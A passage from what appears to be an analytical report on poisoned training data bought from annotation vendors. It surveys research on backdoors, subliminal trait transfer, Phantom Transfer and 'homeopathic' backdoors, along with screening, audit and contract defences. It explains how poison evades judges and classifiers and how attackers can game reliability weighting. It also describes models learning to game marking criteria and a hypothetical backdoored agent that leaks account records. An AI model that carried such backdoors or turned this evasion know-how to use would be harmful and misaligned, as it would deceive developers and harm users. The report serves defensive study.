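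For a choice between two equally likely options, the right weight for the vote of an annotator with accuracy q is ln(q/(1 − q)). The weight is 2.2 at 90% accuracy, 0.62 at 65%, and zero for guessing. Someone who is wrong most of the time gets a negative weight, so their vote counts toward the other option, and an attacker who flipped every label would therefore help the developer find the right answers.

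Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied this method to preference data in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, and also reduced the influence of comparisons on which reliable annotators disagreed. One of their datasets had 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. With DPO training, their method raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Gains were more consistent on another test, AlpacaEval 2, when scores were adjusted for answer length.

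Part of the benefit probably came from discarding unclear cases. The method classed 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting, and the researchers left ties out of training. The method needs several labels for each item, which few public datasets have.

Huang and colleagues studied honest disagreement and did not test an attack. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021), an older experiment on crowd work, did test attacks, and its results are less encouraging. It used 700 documents, each of which ten workers had rated for sentiment from −100 to 100. When 10% of the workers were malicious, the average error of one reliability-weighting method rose to almost 94 points. Two defences, one of which replaces part of the averaging with a median, reduced the error substantially.

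Weighting votes by reliability can even help a patient attacker. Suppose an attacker reaches 90% reliability by labelling ordinary comparisons carefully, while the honest annotators are right 65% of the time. On a comparison with the trigger, the attacker's weight of 2.2 exceeds the combined weight of three honest votes, about 1.9, whereas under a simple majority the attacker would have lost three to one.

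*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, identifies the assumption behind this weakness. Models of annotator differences commonly give each person a single number that stays the same in every context, but the attacker is reliable in every context except one. Scoring people by their own consistency, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests, does not solve the problem. It checks whether an annotator gives the same answer at different times and when the question is reworded, so an attacker who always follows the same secret rule would pass.

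### Training that tolerates bad labels

A developer can also change the training method so that a few bad labels matter less, without judging the annotators. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) adds a correction term to the gap between two answers' scores. A large correction can account for a strange label, so the reward model's scores don't have to change to fit it. The method assumes that few comparisons need a correction, which suits scattered errors. But if the flipped labels all share a trigger, the reward model may learn that pattern, leaving nothing for the correction term to account for. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, 2024) presents training methods with mathematical guarantees for cases where a known fraction of the comparisons is corrupt.

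*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) provides the most direct test of a defence against deliberate flips. Yang, Xu and Lai had earlier found that each flipped label shifts the training of a simplified form of DPO by a fixed amount, which depends on how much the two answers differ. A developer can therefore calculate before training which comparisons would do the most damage if flipped. The defence removes the K most damaging comparisons, whether or not they look suspicious. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

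Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in a set of 160,000 comparisons and measured how far the trained model drifted from one trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the most influential comparisons, removing them cut the drift from 0.155 to 0.018, and a softer version of this defence cut it to 0.064. The defence did much less against an attacker who chose flips to steer the model towards a particular target. Its best version left a drift of 0.118, only 9% below the 0.130 measured with just a penalty on drift.

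A developer must also guess K. If the attacker flipped more than K labels, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds, and if K is too high, the developer throws away good comparisons. In further tests with smaller attacks, the defence could do more harm than the attack. This matters because the backdoors in earlier experiments required 0.5% to 5% of labels, not 30%. The main results come from a simple model that works on fixed numerical summaries of the text, and Yang and colleagues ran only preliminary tests on more complex models.

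*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* limits any one annotator's influence by fitting a separate set of preferences for each person and taking the median. Suppose five annotators' labels imply that the reward for a longer answer should be 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 50. The average is about 10, but the median is 0.2, and it would stay 0.2 even if the last figure were 5,000. Each person has to label enough varied comparisons for a separate estimate, and the median gives no protection once attackers are in the majority.

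This method only approximately removes the incentive to misreport. The same paper proves that, in the general case, removing it completely can make the resulting model k times worse for the group than the best possible one, where k is the number of annotators. This is because a rule that removes the incentive completely must in effect follow one fixed annotator or consider only two outcomes.

### Limits on how much one person may contribute

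A simpler way to restrict an annotator's influence is to limit how many items they can supply. Without a limit, a few people often do most of the work. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) notes that contributions are usually very uneven. It cites one dataset in which 99 workers wrote more than 100,000 examples and another in which 387 wrote over 400,000 sentences, an average of more than 1,000 each in both cases. At that average, 250 poisoned examples would be about a quarter of one person's work.

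Some projects already limit how much one worker can label, but for a different purpose. *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation* (2023) describes a cap of 20% of the tweets in a task per worker, which keeps one person's habits from dominating the results. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, that cap would let one person label 20,000, or 40 times the 500 that make up 0.5%.

A cap protects against poisoning only if it is well below the number of examples an attack needs. The table compares two caps for a set of 100,000 comparisons, each labelled once. It assumes that the attack needs 500 poisoned comparisons, that one recruit in 1,000 is willing to take part, that each item takes three minutes to label and that each recruit needs two hours of paid training.

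| | Cap of 1,000 items | Cap of 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators needed | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of hiring at least one willing attacker | 10% | 63% |
| Attackers needed | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of hiring enough attackers | 10% | 0.4% |
| Training hours, on top of 5,000 hours of labelling | 200 | 2,000 |
| Test answers under the square-root rule | About 3,200 | 10,000 |

The lower cap makes the developer more likely to hire at least one attacker, but much less likely to hire the five needed, who would also have to find one another and agree on a trigger. This benefit disappears if the vendor's identity checks let one person open five accounts.

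The lower cap also weakens other checks. In Huang and colleagues' data, the lowest reliability scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few items, because there was too little evidence for the method to assess them. A developer that spreads work thinly will know less about each annotator. For specialist work, a low cap may be impossible, because a vendor might find only a dozen people able to judge answers about maritime insurance. Those dozen could also be the only people writing on the subject, so capping their share of the full dataset would not limit their influence over the data on maritime insurance.

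### Limits on how much one vendor may contribute

Capping each vendor's share of the data works against attacks that need a large percentage of it, because a vendor with a small share would have to corrupt much of its own work. But if 100 poisoned demonstrations are enough, the cap would have to be below 100 to stop a single vendor, and a dataset of 100,000 demonstrations would then need more than 1,000 vendors.

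A developer that uses several vendors can check one vendor's work against another's. It could send 2,000 of one vendor's comparisons to a second vendor, without the original labels, and see how often the two disagree. Honest annotators also often disagree, so the overall rate would reveal only heavy tampering. Disagreement concentrated on one subject, one annotator or one unusual phrase would be more informative.

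For each additional vendor, the developer has to negotiate another contract, show its specifications to another company and rely on that company's password security. It may also lose the volume discounts and experienced teams that come with a large order. A developer worried mainly about leaks would therefore want few vendors, but if its main worry is poisoned preference labels, it would want at least two for each important subject.

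## Poisoned data that inspection does not find

Expert review, voting and comparison of two vendors' work can expose a poisoned example only if it looks different from a clean one. A program can check a whole delivery instead of a sample, but that does not help if it cannot recognise poisoned examples.

Developers can screen data automatically in several ways. The simplest programs count words and flag examples containing words that are unusually common in the delivery. Others turn each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for outliers or suspicious clusters. Developers can also use a judge, a language model instructed to look for signs of tampering.

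These methods work against poison that leaves visible marks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested word counts and a judge on a public dataset whose poisoned examples contained the made-up word "BadMagick", and each method caught all of them. In a set about Israeli dishes, word counts caught none of the poisoned examples, but the judge caught all of them when given a full description of the attack. Most of their work concerns poison that neither method can find, and it builds on a discovery from 2025.

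### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even if that output never mentions the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, so someone inspecting the training data would see only numbers. The student often becomes more likely to name owls as its favourite animal, and may bring them into answers to everyday questions.

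In the original experiments, the teacher and student had to start from the same base model for the effect to appear. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' proof that, if the two models share their starting weights, one sufficiently small training step on any text the teacher generated moves the student towards the teacher. A plausible reason is that the instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates, and the student can match them most easily by making a similar internal change. When the original researchers trained a Qwen model on text from GPT-4o, which has a different base, the effect almost disappeared. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

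This matters when a vendor secretly uses a chatbot to write the data, because the vendor also hides which chatbot it was and what instructions it had. The risk is clearest for a developer that builds on an open model, since an annotator can run the same model with private instructions. A developer with its own secret base model is exposed mainly through its own products, for example if an annotator working for OpenAI gets the answers from ChatGPT. Even then, the risk arises only if the chatbot has a trait the developer does not want.

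A model may pass on a trait just by rewording text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports an experiment in which a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased text faithfully and a student model was trained on the paraphrases. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18 when the text contradicted the preference. An annotator who writes honest answers and has a chatbot polish them could therefore pass on a trait of the chatbot. This experiment also used a teacher and student with the same base model.

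The effect is fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the ordinary procedure passed on a simple preference in only one of four models, and failed for a more complex bias, the claim that AI is superior to humans. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One of their student models mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without it. The untrained model mentioned them in 9%.

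Nief and colleagues also concluded that the effect was a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Feng and colleagues refuted this by showing that full fine-tuning also passed on a teacher's preference for cats strongly when the student trained on 500,000 of the teacher's number lists. With 25,800 lists, a fully fine-tuned student named cats as its favourite in 3% of answers, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest add-on. A buyer that tests a delivery with one training method and then uses it with another could therefore get a very different result.

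### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, first published in February 2026 and later revised, Draganov and colleagues tested whether hidden influence could work in ordinary training data and between unrelated models. They started from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 general instructions, and had Google's Gemma-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write brief answers. They also privately instructed the model writing the answers to feel warmly about a target, which was Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that contained a word from a list related to the target or in which a judge detected the target.

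The remaining data looked like examples of brief answers. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the teacher with the British target answered "A software intermediary." The researchers fine-tuned four models on data like this and asked each 50 versions of the request "Name your favourite…". Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target. GPT-4.1, trained on Gemma's answers, named Reagan in about 80% of its replies, Catholicism in 64%, the United Kingdom in 50% and Stalin in 33%.

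The effect did not require a shared base model, but its strength was hard to predict. In later tests, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of answers, while Gemma-4-12B did so in only 6%. GPT-4.1 failed as a teacher for the Stalin data, perhaps because it would not play an admirer of Stalin convincingly.

The paper counts eleven defences that work on the data, including a baseline that removes 10% of the examples at random. The other ten are two versions of word counting, two judges, a paraphraser that rewrites every answer, four programs that look for outliers or clusters, and a classifier trained on known poison. One of the judges was given the target and an explanation of how the attack worked. Neither the word counts nor the judges flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples. The judge that was not given information about the attack flagged at most 1.2% of them but 7.8% of a clean dataset,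 so its flags were not evidence of poison.

The table gives the share of answers in which GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on what each defence left.

| Target | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrasing | Classifier trained on known poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

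Paraphrasing cut mentions of Reagan by more than two thirds, so Draganov and colleagues are too harsh on it when they call the effect of judging and paraphrasing marginal. But a developer could not rely on paraphrasing, because mentions of the United Kingdom went up. It also replaces the writing the developer paid for with another model's output.

The classifier is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers describe it as unrealistically strong because it learned from real poisoned examples for the same four targets. But when it sorted examples into five groups, four poisoned and one clean, it was right only about 30% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. It stopped the Stalin attack, but its failure on the other three shows that this small classifier had learned little, and a better one might do more.

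### What the hidden signal might be

In *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, a post about their results, the researchers admit that they do not know what the poison is and cannot locate it in the data even when they know the target. Feng and colleagues describe later investigations, which found that the data keeps subtle traces of the teacher's preference and that judges and people can often identify that preference by reading the data.

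Some of the answers that the informed judge removed suggest what such traces look like. A list of things people forget for a party included "bin liners", and a message of sympathy began with "Oh, love". Fainter British traces may have survived in thousands of answers that the judge passed. This would also explain why the attack works between unrelated models, since they all learned to associate certain phrases with certain countries and beliefs from human writing.

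A reviewer might recognise that a whole dataset leans towards something even though no single example deserves removal. This differs from what most screening programs do, and early results are mixed. A comment on the post *subliminal learning across models* describes showing Claude three datasets and asking whether they were poisoned and how. Claude recognised the Stalin data as pro-Russian and hostile to Western values, but thought the New York data was meant to encourage made-up facts and the British data to make a model worse at design.

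### How much of the data has to be poisoned

Draganov and colleagues' main experiments used only poisoned examples. In smaller tests, they added clean examples and found that 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000, both 40% poisoned. They concluded that this attack depends on the percentage of poisoned examples, unlike the backdoors studied by Souly and colleagues, which took a nearly constant number. A reader of the Draganov post suggested that the attacks differ because clean answers don't affect a backdoor, but each one works against a preference that is supposed to show everywhere.

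The comparison is weak evidence, though. The post also reports that the attack had no effect when poisoned answers to open-ended requests were mixed half and half with clean examples, so it was probably weak at a 40% share too, whatever the size of the dataset. Either way, a vendor is unlikely to change the general sympathies of a developer's model like this by supplying 2% of the demonstrations, and would have a much better chance if it supplied all the data for one stage of training.

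Draganov and colleagues also built a backdoor, using 25,000 poisoned examples in a set of 50,000. They instructed Gemma to admire Reagan when rewording the questions and to admire Catholicism when answering them. The trained models favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned Reagan, and the informed judge and the paraphraser again failed to prevent this. Questions that mentioned the United States triggered the backdoor more weakly. The reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target, worked much less well.

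### Questioning the trained model

A developer can also train a model on the suspect data and audit that model. Draganov and colleagues did this with Petri, a tool in which one model questions the model being audited and another grades the conversation. Petri gave poisoned and clean models almost the same scores.

Blunter questions, such as "What's your favourite thing?", worked better. When the researchers had a judge decide whether something was off in the answers, the judge said yes in 100% of the evaluations of models with the plain pro-Reagan attack and in 30% for the clean model. With so many false alarms, an auditor needs a clean model for comparison. A developer can usually use its own model from before it was trained on the new data. Results were mixed when the auditor wrote the start of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model finish it.

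Both methods did much worse on models with the Reagan backdoor, since few auditors would think to mention Reagan before asking about religion.

### Clean data that brings out a backdoor

Training a test model on each delivery separately can show what the data does even when nobody can see anything wrong with it, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, November 2026) found a case in which this test fails. They named the effect after homeopathy, whose practitioners claim that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

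Clarke and colleagues instructed the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. These were the poisoned lists. For the clean lists, the same model worked without that instruction, for users with other names or none. No training example contained a German word. A student model trained only on the poisoned lists never answered in German, even when a question mentioned Michael. When 100,000 clean lists were added to the poisoned ones, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

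Adding clean data also makes training longer, so the researchers trained a student on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps. It still never answered in German. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, still without clean data, produced at most 4% German answers. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all the examples.

The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples were obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, again given in answer to Michael. Training on 600 of these examples made Qwen3-8B talk like someone from the 19th century in 8% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples of current bird names raised the share to 72%. A third experiment used examples of a model gaming its marking criteria, under a prompt that asked it to. Under the same prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers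 7% of the time without clean examples and 16% when four fifths of the examples were clean.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as an explanation. In this model, two features could account for the German answers, the task of continuing a list and the name Michael. They always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the data don't indicate which one matters. Training favours the explanation that requires the smaller change to the student. The task shapes the entire question and answer, while the name is a single word, so connecting German with the task requires a smaller change. The student answers ordinary questions in English because they contain no list of numbers.

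The clean examples contain the same task with no connection to German, so the task can't be the explanation. The only remaining explanation is the name, which can appear in any question.

With constants the researchers chose for illustration, their formula predicts that the student acquires about 3% of the trait from 5,000 poisoned examples alone, and about 76% when 100,000 clean examples are added. These figures resemble the experimental results, but this is weak evidence for the formula because the researchers could choose the constants freely. Better evidence is that the formula also explains why clean data strengthens the trait most when it closely resembles the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the student produced no German. However, the regression model cannot explain why another student, Gemma-3-4b, acquired the trait from about 50,000 poisoned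 lists alone.

### Testing deliveries one at a time

Suppose a small vendor delivers 5,000 demonstrations containing a backdoor of this kind. The developer trains a test model on them and asks it a wide range of questions. Some happen to contain the trigger, but the developer finds nothing. The developer accepts the delivery and mixes it with 100,000 similar demonstrations from a larger vendor, which are harmless and have passed the same test. The backdoor appears only in the final model, which is trained on the combined data.

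This kind of poisoning can happen without anyone planning it. Clarke and colleagues point out that developers often combine the outputs of several specialised models. If one model has an unwanted behaviour, the subject it specialises in could act as the trigger, and the other models' outputs could supply contrasting examples without that behaviour. The same might happen if one vendor's annotators answered all the questions on maritime insurance using a chatbot with an unwanted behaviour, while other vendors' annotators wrote honest answers about other kinds of insurance.

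A more informative test would be to train two models on the planned mixture, one with the new delivery and one without, and compare their answers. The auditor would still have to ask questions that contain the trigger. That is easier here than for most backdoors, because the trigger has to be something found in the poisoned examples but not in the clean ones. The developer can therefore list the names, phrases and formats that are much more common in the new delivery than elsewhere, and include each of them in the test questions. A small-scale test could still miss the effect, since the same poisoned share that worked in a large training set sometimes did nothing in a small one.

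Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as its templates and tags, before mixing data from different sources. They have not tested this. It would stop a vendor's standard opening line from acting as a trigger, but not something in the content itself, such as a subject or a person's name.

### How far these results reach

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 is a commercial model, but it is several generations behind today's. There is little reason to expect size alone to protect a model. When Draganov and colleagues tried to make three sizes of Gemma-3 express admiration for 30 public figures, the attack worked for more figures on the 27-billion-parameter version than on the smaller ones. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, or full fine-tuning of larger models.

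The hidden traits were also simple, mostly a favourite animal, person or place. This makes the attack less alarming for complex behaviour, but it remains a commercial concern because a preference for one brand of accounting software is just as simple. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can also pass on a backdoor, better letter counting and a tendency to hack in a simulated workplace, although success depended heavily on the set-up. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, showed that data with readable content can also pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

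Ordinary poisoning is simpler for most attackers, and a developer that stopped screening because of *Phantom Transfer* would let it through. Draganov and colleagues also tested their informed judge on four other covert attacks, and it caught every poisoned example. In two of those attacks, the examples carried messages in a secret code, and the judge had the codebook.

### Looking inside the model

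An auditor with access to a model's weights can examine its internal activity instead of having to guess the right question to ask it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes this activity in ways that reveal the subject. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that comparing activity before and after training can reveal a preference learned from number lists. A developer's training data, however, covers thousands of subjects, which could make the trace of any one much fainter.

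Egan and colleagues went further and looked for a trait without knowing what it was. A suspect teacher wrote datasets for several tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the same base model on each. Each copy learns different skills, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change every copy in much the same way, so they looked for the most consistent part of the changes. Strengthening that part made the model mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other things, and removing it weakened the preference with almost no loss of skill.

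If a developer suspects that one chatbot wrote all of a vendor's data on several subjects, it could try this method on that data. The method always returns something, even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It has worked on animal preferences, but it might miss a case like the German backdoor, where each poisoned dataset has no effect until the developer adds clean data.

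An audit is easier to trust if its success rate is known. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with deliberately hidden behaviours on which auditors can practise. The measured rate applies only to the kinds of behaviour that somebody thought to hide, and testing data reviewers with planted poisoned examples has the same limit.

Once an audit finds a trait, the developer still has to work out whose data caused it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. On one Qwen model with a hidden preference for dogs, the 30% of examples with the highest scores were enough to produce the full effect, so the methods had identified the right data. They were less accurate for a preference for elephants. On another model,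 OLMo-3, ranking whole examples was hardly better than chance for anything but dogs. Scoring individual tokens worked better, but the strongest technique required several more teacher models with different preferences, which a deceived buyer would not have.

The developer could instead retrain the model several times, leaving out a different vendor's data each time, to see whose omission makes the trait disappear. That is expensive, and it could lead the developer to blame the wrong company. In the German experiment, leaving out either the 5,000 poisoned lists or the 100,000 clean ones would remove the backdoor.

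## What a contract can secure

A developer that traces a backdoor to the right vendor may still recover nothing, because its claim depends on what the vendor promised. Contracts between leading developers and their vendors are mostly secret. The data companies Appen and Scale AI both class their contract terms as confidential, so the best public evidence is vendors' standard terms.

Appen's *Master Services Agreement* (2021) is a blank template for annotation and data collection. Scale AI's *Master Software and Services Agreement* (2022) applied from May to December of that year to customers who had not signed a separate contract. They indicate the terms a buyer gets if it doesn't ask for more, but both are old, and a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year can probably negotiate better ones.

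The table lists promises a developer might seek. The last column uses a week because Appen gives customers five business days to check its work.

| Promise | What would show a breach | Who holds the evidence | Would it surface within a week? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data matches the specification | Items that differ from the order | The developer | Often, if the fault is common and visible |
| The named people made it | Login, identity and payment records | The vendor | Rarely |
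| Nobody used AI without saying so | Chat histories, records of pasting | The annotator, sometimes the vendor | Sometimes, from patterns across the delivery |
| The vendor uses only approved subcontractors | Invoices, accounts on the vendor's systems | The vendor and the subcontractor | Rarely |
| The vendor reports intrusions promptly | System logs, and the date the vendor learned of the intrusion | The vendor | Only if the vendor has already found the intruder |
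| The developer may audit | A refused request | The developer | Only if it asks at once |
| The vendor replaces bad data | A refused or faulty replacement | Both | Only if the developer has already found the fault |
| The vendor covers claims by outsiders | A refusal to pay | The developer | No, because such claims come later |

### Specification and acceptance

Under Appen's template, a customer who wants changes must ask in writing and give reasons in reasonable detail. Silence counts as acceptance, and so does "productive use" of the data, which probably includes starting a training run.

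Five days gives reviewers enough time to notice gibberish but not to look for poison. If 250 items in a delivery of 100,000 are poisoned, and reviewers spend ten minutes on each item and recognise only a tenth of the poisoned ones they read, they need about 2,000 hours to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. That is a full working week for fifty people.

The specification also has to prohibit tampering separately, or a vendor could argue that poisoned items fall within the allowance for honest errors.

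A deadline that runs from discovery would suit hidden faults better. UNCITRAL's *Default rules for data provision contracts (fourth revision)* (2025), a draft by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, discusses a rule requiring the buyer to report a fault "within a reasonable time after discovering it". The commission's February 2026 draft has no such rule. Vendors can fairly object to an open-ended deadline, since they could face claims years after spending the money and losing the records. The UN convention on sales of goods, on which the commission modelled its draft, normally sets an outer limit of two years, but Appen's template excludes that convention.

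### Warranties of origin and human authorship

A warranty is a contractual promise that a stated fact is true, with a remedy if it is not. Appen warrants for 90 days that its work meets "generally accepted industry standards". This promise covers how the company works, so a vendor that ran the usual checks could keep it and still deliver poisoned data. Appen does not warrant quality or accuracy, or any data it obtains from third parties at the customer's request. Scale supplied its output "as is" and made the customer solely responsible for judging whether it was suitable.

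Neither company promised that people would write the answers. That is unsurprising, because Appen's template predates ChatGPT's release and Scale's terms expired the day after it.

A developer that wants a vendor to promise that a qualified person wrote every item has to settle who bears the risk of deception. If the vendor gives an unqualified warranty, it is in breach whenever an unqualified person writes items through a borrowed account, even if the vendor knew nothing about it. If the vendor gives the warranty only "to its knowledge", the developer must prove what the vendor knew, and a vendor that checks less is less likely to have known.

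A ban on undisclosed AI use is hard to enforce for a single answer but easier for a whole delivery. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of human answers would flag about 20 in a delivery of 2,000 answers written entirely by people. If it flags 300, chatbots almost certainly wrote many of them, although the developer cannot tell which. The contract would have to name the classifier and the limit on flagged answers, or the vendor could dispute both. It would also have to define which AI help is permitted, such as spelling correction.

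### Subcontractors, annotators and owners

A developer can require the vendor to get its approval before using a subcontractor and, through a flow-down clause, to impose the same duties on everyone further down the chain. Appen and Scale both accept flow-down clauses for confidential information. Appen must bind its contractors to confidentiality terms "not materially less protective" than its own. Neither has a similar clause for integrity, and Appen can give work to independent contractors without asking the customer.

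A flow-down clause does not usually let the developer sue an annotator, because the annotator signed a contract with someone else. The developer therefore needs the vendor to accept liability for its subcontractors' and annotators' acts as if they were its own. The vendor can then try to recover the money from them, but an annotator who earned $3,000 cannot cover the loss from a ruined model.

A supplier's ownership can change during a contract too. Appen's template lets either side end the contract if a direct competitor acquires or takes control of the other. Meta's purchase of about 49% of Scale might not have triggered such a clause, since control usually means a majority stake. A developer worried about a rival's influence would need a clause triggered by a smaller stake, such as 20%.

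### Notice of intrusions and the right to audit

Neither Scale's nor Appen's published agreement requires the vendor to tell customers about an intrusion. Scale promised a security programme designed to protect the integrity of its output, while Appen promised safeguards only for material that customers supply.

A useful notice clause would cover possible changes to data as well as theft, and would apply to deliveries the developer has already accepted. If a vendor reports in June that an intruder had access from March 24 to March 30, the developer can concentrate on files that were in the vendor's storage that week and compare them with earlier copies. This helps even if nobody sues. However, the deadline normally starts only when the vendor learns of the intrusion, so a vendor with poor monitoring can comply while telling the developer nothing for months.

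Most evidence of a broken promise about where data came from is in the vendor's records. Without a right to audit them, the developer might have to start legal proceedings to see them, even though it needs them to decide whether it has a case. Neither Appen nor Scale gave customers this right in its standard terms. To be useful a year later, the right has to continue after the developer accepts the data, extend to subcontractors, and come with a requirement that the vendor keep its records for as long as the developer may need to investigate.

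### Replacement, indemnities and caps

If Appen breaks its 90-day warranty, it must redo the work, or refund the fee for the faulty part if it cannot. This remedy is sensible if the developer has not used the data yet. The UN commission's draft similarly notes that a supplier can readily cure faulty data by supplying it again. Replacing the data works for a spreadsheet, but it does not fix a model already trained on the faulty version.

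An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually from an outsider's claim. Both vendors' indemnities cover only claims that their work or technology infringes American intellectual property rights. If a poisoned agent leaked a shop's customer records and the shop's customers sued the developer, neither vendor would owe anything under its indemnity. Scale's terms also required its own customers to cover Scale's losses from claims about their use of the output.

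Both vendors also exclude indirect losses, such as lost business, and cap their liability for other losses. Scale capped its liability at the fees for the six months before the event that caused it, and also excluded losses from "data inaccuracy" and the cost of substitute services. Appen's cap is the amount paid under the order in the 12 months before the claim, so it can shrink while a backdoor goes unnoticed.

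Vendors can reasonably argue for liability caps. They seldom know how a developer will use their data, and the cost of retraining depends on the developer's choices. A small firm could not insure against every use of a $2,000 task. Appen notes that its prices reflect these limits, so a developer that wants a higher cap should expect to pay for it.

Liability caps may not protect a dishonest vendor. California, whose law governs Appen's template, does not enforce a clause that exempts a company from responsibility for its own fraud. But if an annotator poisoned the data without the vendor's knowledge, the vendor would argue that the fraud was not its own.

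### An invented two-million-dollar claim

In this hypothetical case, a developer pays $2 million on delivery for 20,000 demonstrations of customer-service work. The contract has a one-week acceptance period, a 90-day warranty and a liability cap equal to the fee. The developer reads a sample, accepts the delivery and trains its model. A year after delivery, a user discovers that the model sends account records to an outside address whenever a certain phrase appears. Engineers find 150 demonstrations in the vendor's files that contain both the phrase and the harmful action. Retraining and retesting the model will cost $30 million.

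To win, the developer must prove that the 150 demonstrations were in the delivery when it arrived and that they caused the backdoor. If the developer did not record a digital fingerprint of the files that day, the vendor can suggest that one of the developer's own staff added the demonstrations. The most direct way to test whether they caused the backdoor is to retrain the model without them, which is the $30 million job the developer wants the vendor to pay for. A smaller test is cheaper but easier to dispute. The vendor might also cite the experiment by Clarke and colleagues in which a backdoor appeared only after they added clean data, and argue that the backdoor came from combining its work with another vendor's.

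Even then, the developer has to show that the cause was a broken promise. If the vendor promised only industry-standard work, it can point to its reviewers' approvals and annotators' test scores and argue that it did what other vendors do.

The deadlines are a separate obstacle, because the acceptance period ended 51 weeks before the discovery and the warranty about nine months before it. The developer might overcome this by showing that the vendor knew about the poison and hid it, but the evidence for that would be in the vendor's records.

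Even if the developer overcomes all of this, the cap limits its award to $2 million, about 7% of the cost of retraining. It could get nothing under a cap like Appen's, which counts only payments made in the 12 months before the claim. If the developer files a month after the discovery, it will have made its only payment 13 months earlier. A tribunal might also class retraining as an indirect loss, in which case the developer could not recover the cost whatever the cap.

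Suppose the developer has a 40% chance of proving cause and breach and, if it does, a 30% chance of getting past the deadlines. Its chance of doing both is then 12%. The table gives the average award before legal costs, assuming that retraining counts as a direct loss.

| | Cap of $2 million | Cap of $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day warranty | $240,000 | $3.6 million |
| Claims allowed for two years | $800,000 | $12 million |

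Under the original terms, the case would probably cost more to bring than it would recover. Better records would help as much as better terms. If the records raised the chance of proving cause and breach from 40% to 80%, every figure in the table would double.

A high liability cap is worth little if the vendor cannot pay. Sama, an annotation company, is winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to creditors described in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). A developer that now found a fault in Sama's past work would have to seek compensation alongside its other creditors.

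The developer could avoid some of these problems by holding back part of the price. If it kept 20% for two years, it would still hold $400,000 when it found the backdoor, and the vendor would have to bring the claim. Both published agreements rule this out. Appen forbids customers to withhold or offset payments, and Scale's fees were "not subject to set-off".

### When the contract is silent

The UN commission UNCITRAL's *Draft model legislative provisions on contracts for the provision of data* (2026) would supply missing contract terms in countries that adopted them. Data would have to match the agreed description and, unless the parties agree otherwise, have the characteristics a buyer may reasonably expect, including authenticity and integrity. UNCITRAL's explanatory note defines authenticity as the data's origin and integrity as "whether the data remains unaltered". A buyer that had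 negotiated nothing would therefore have some protection for all three claims that make up integrity in this report's wider sense.

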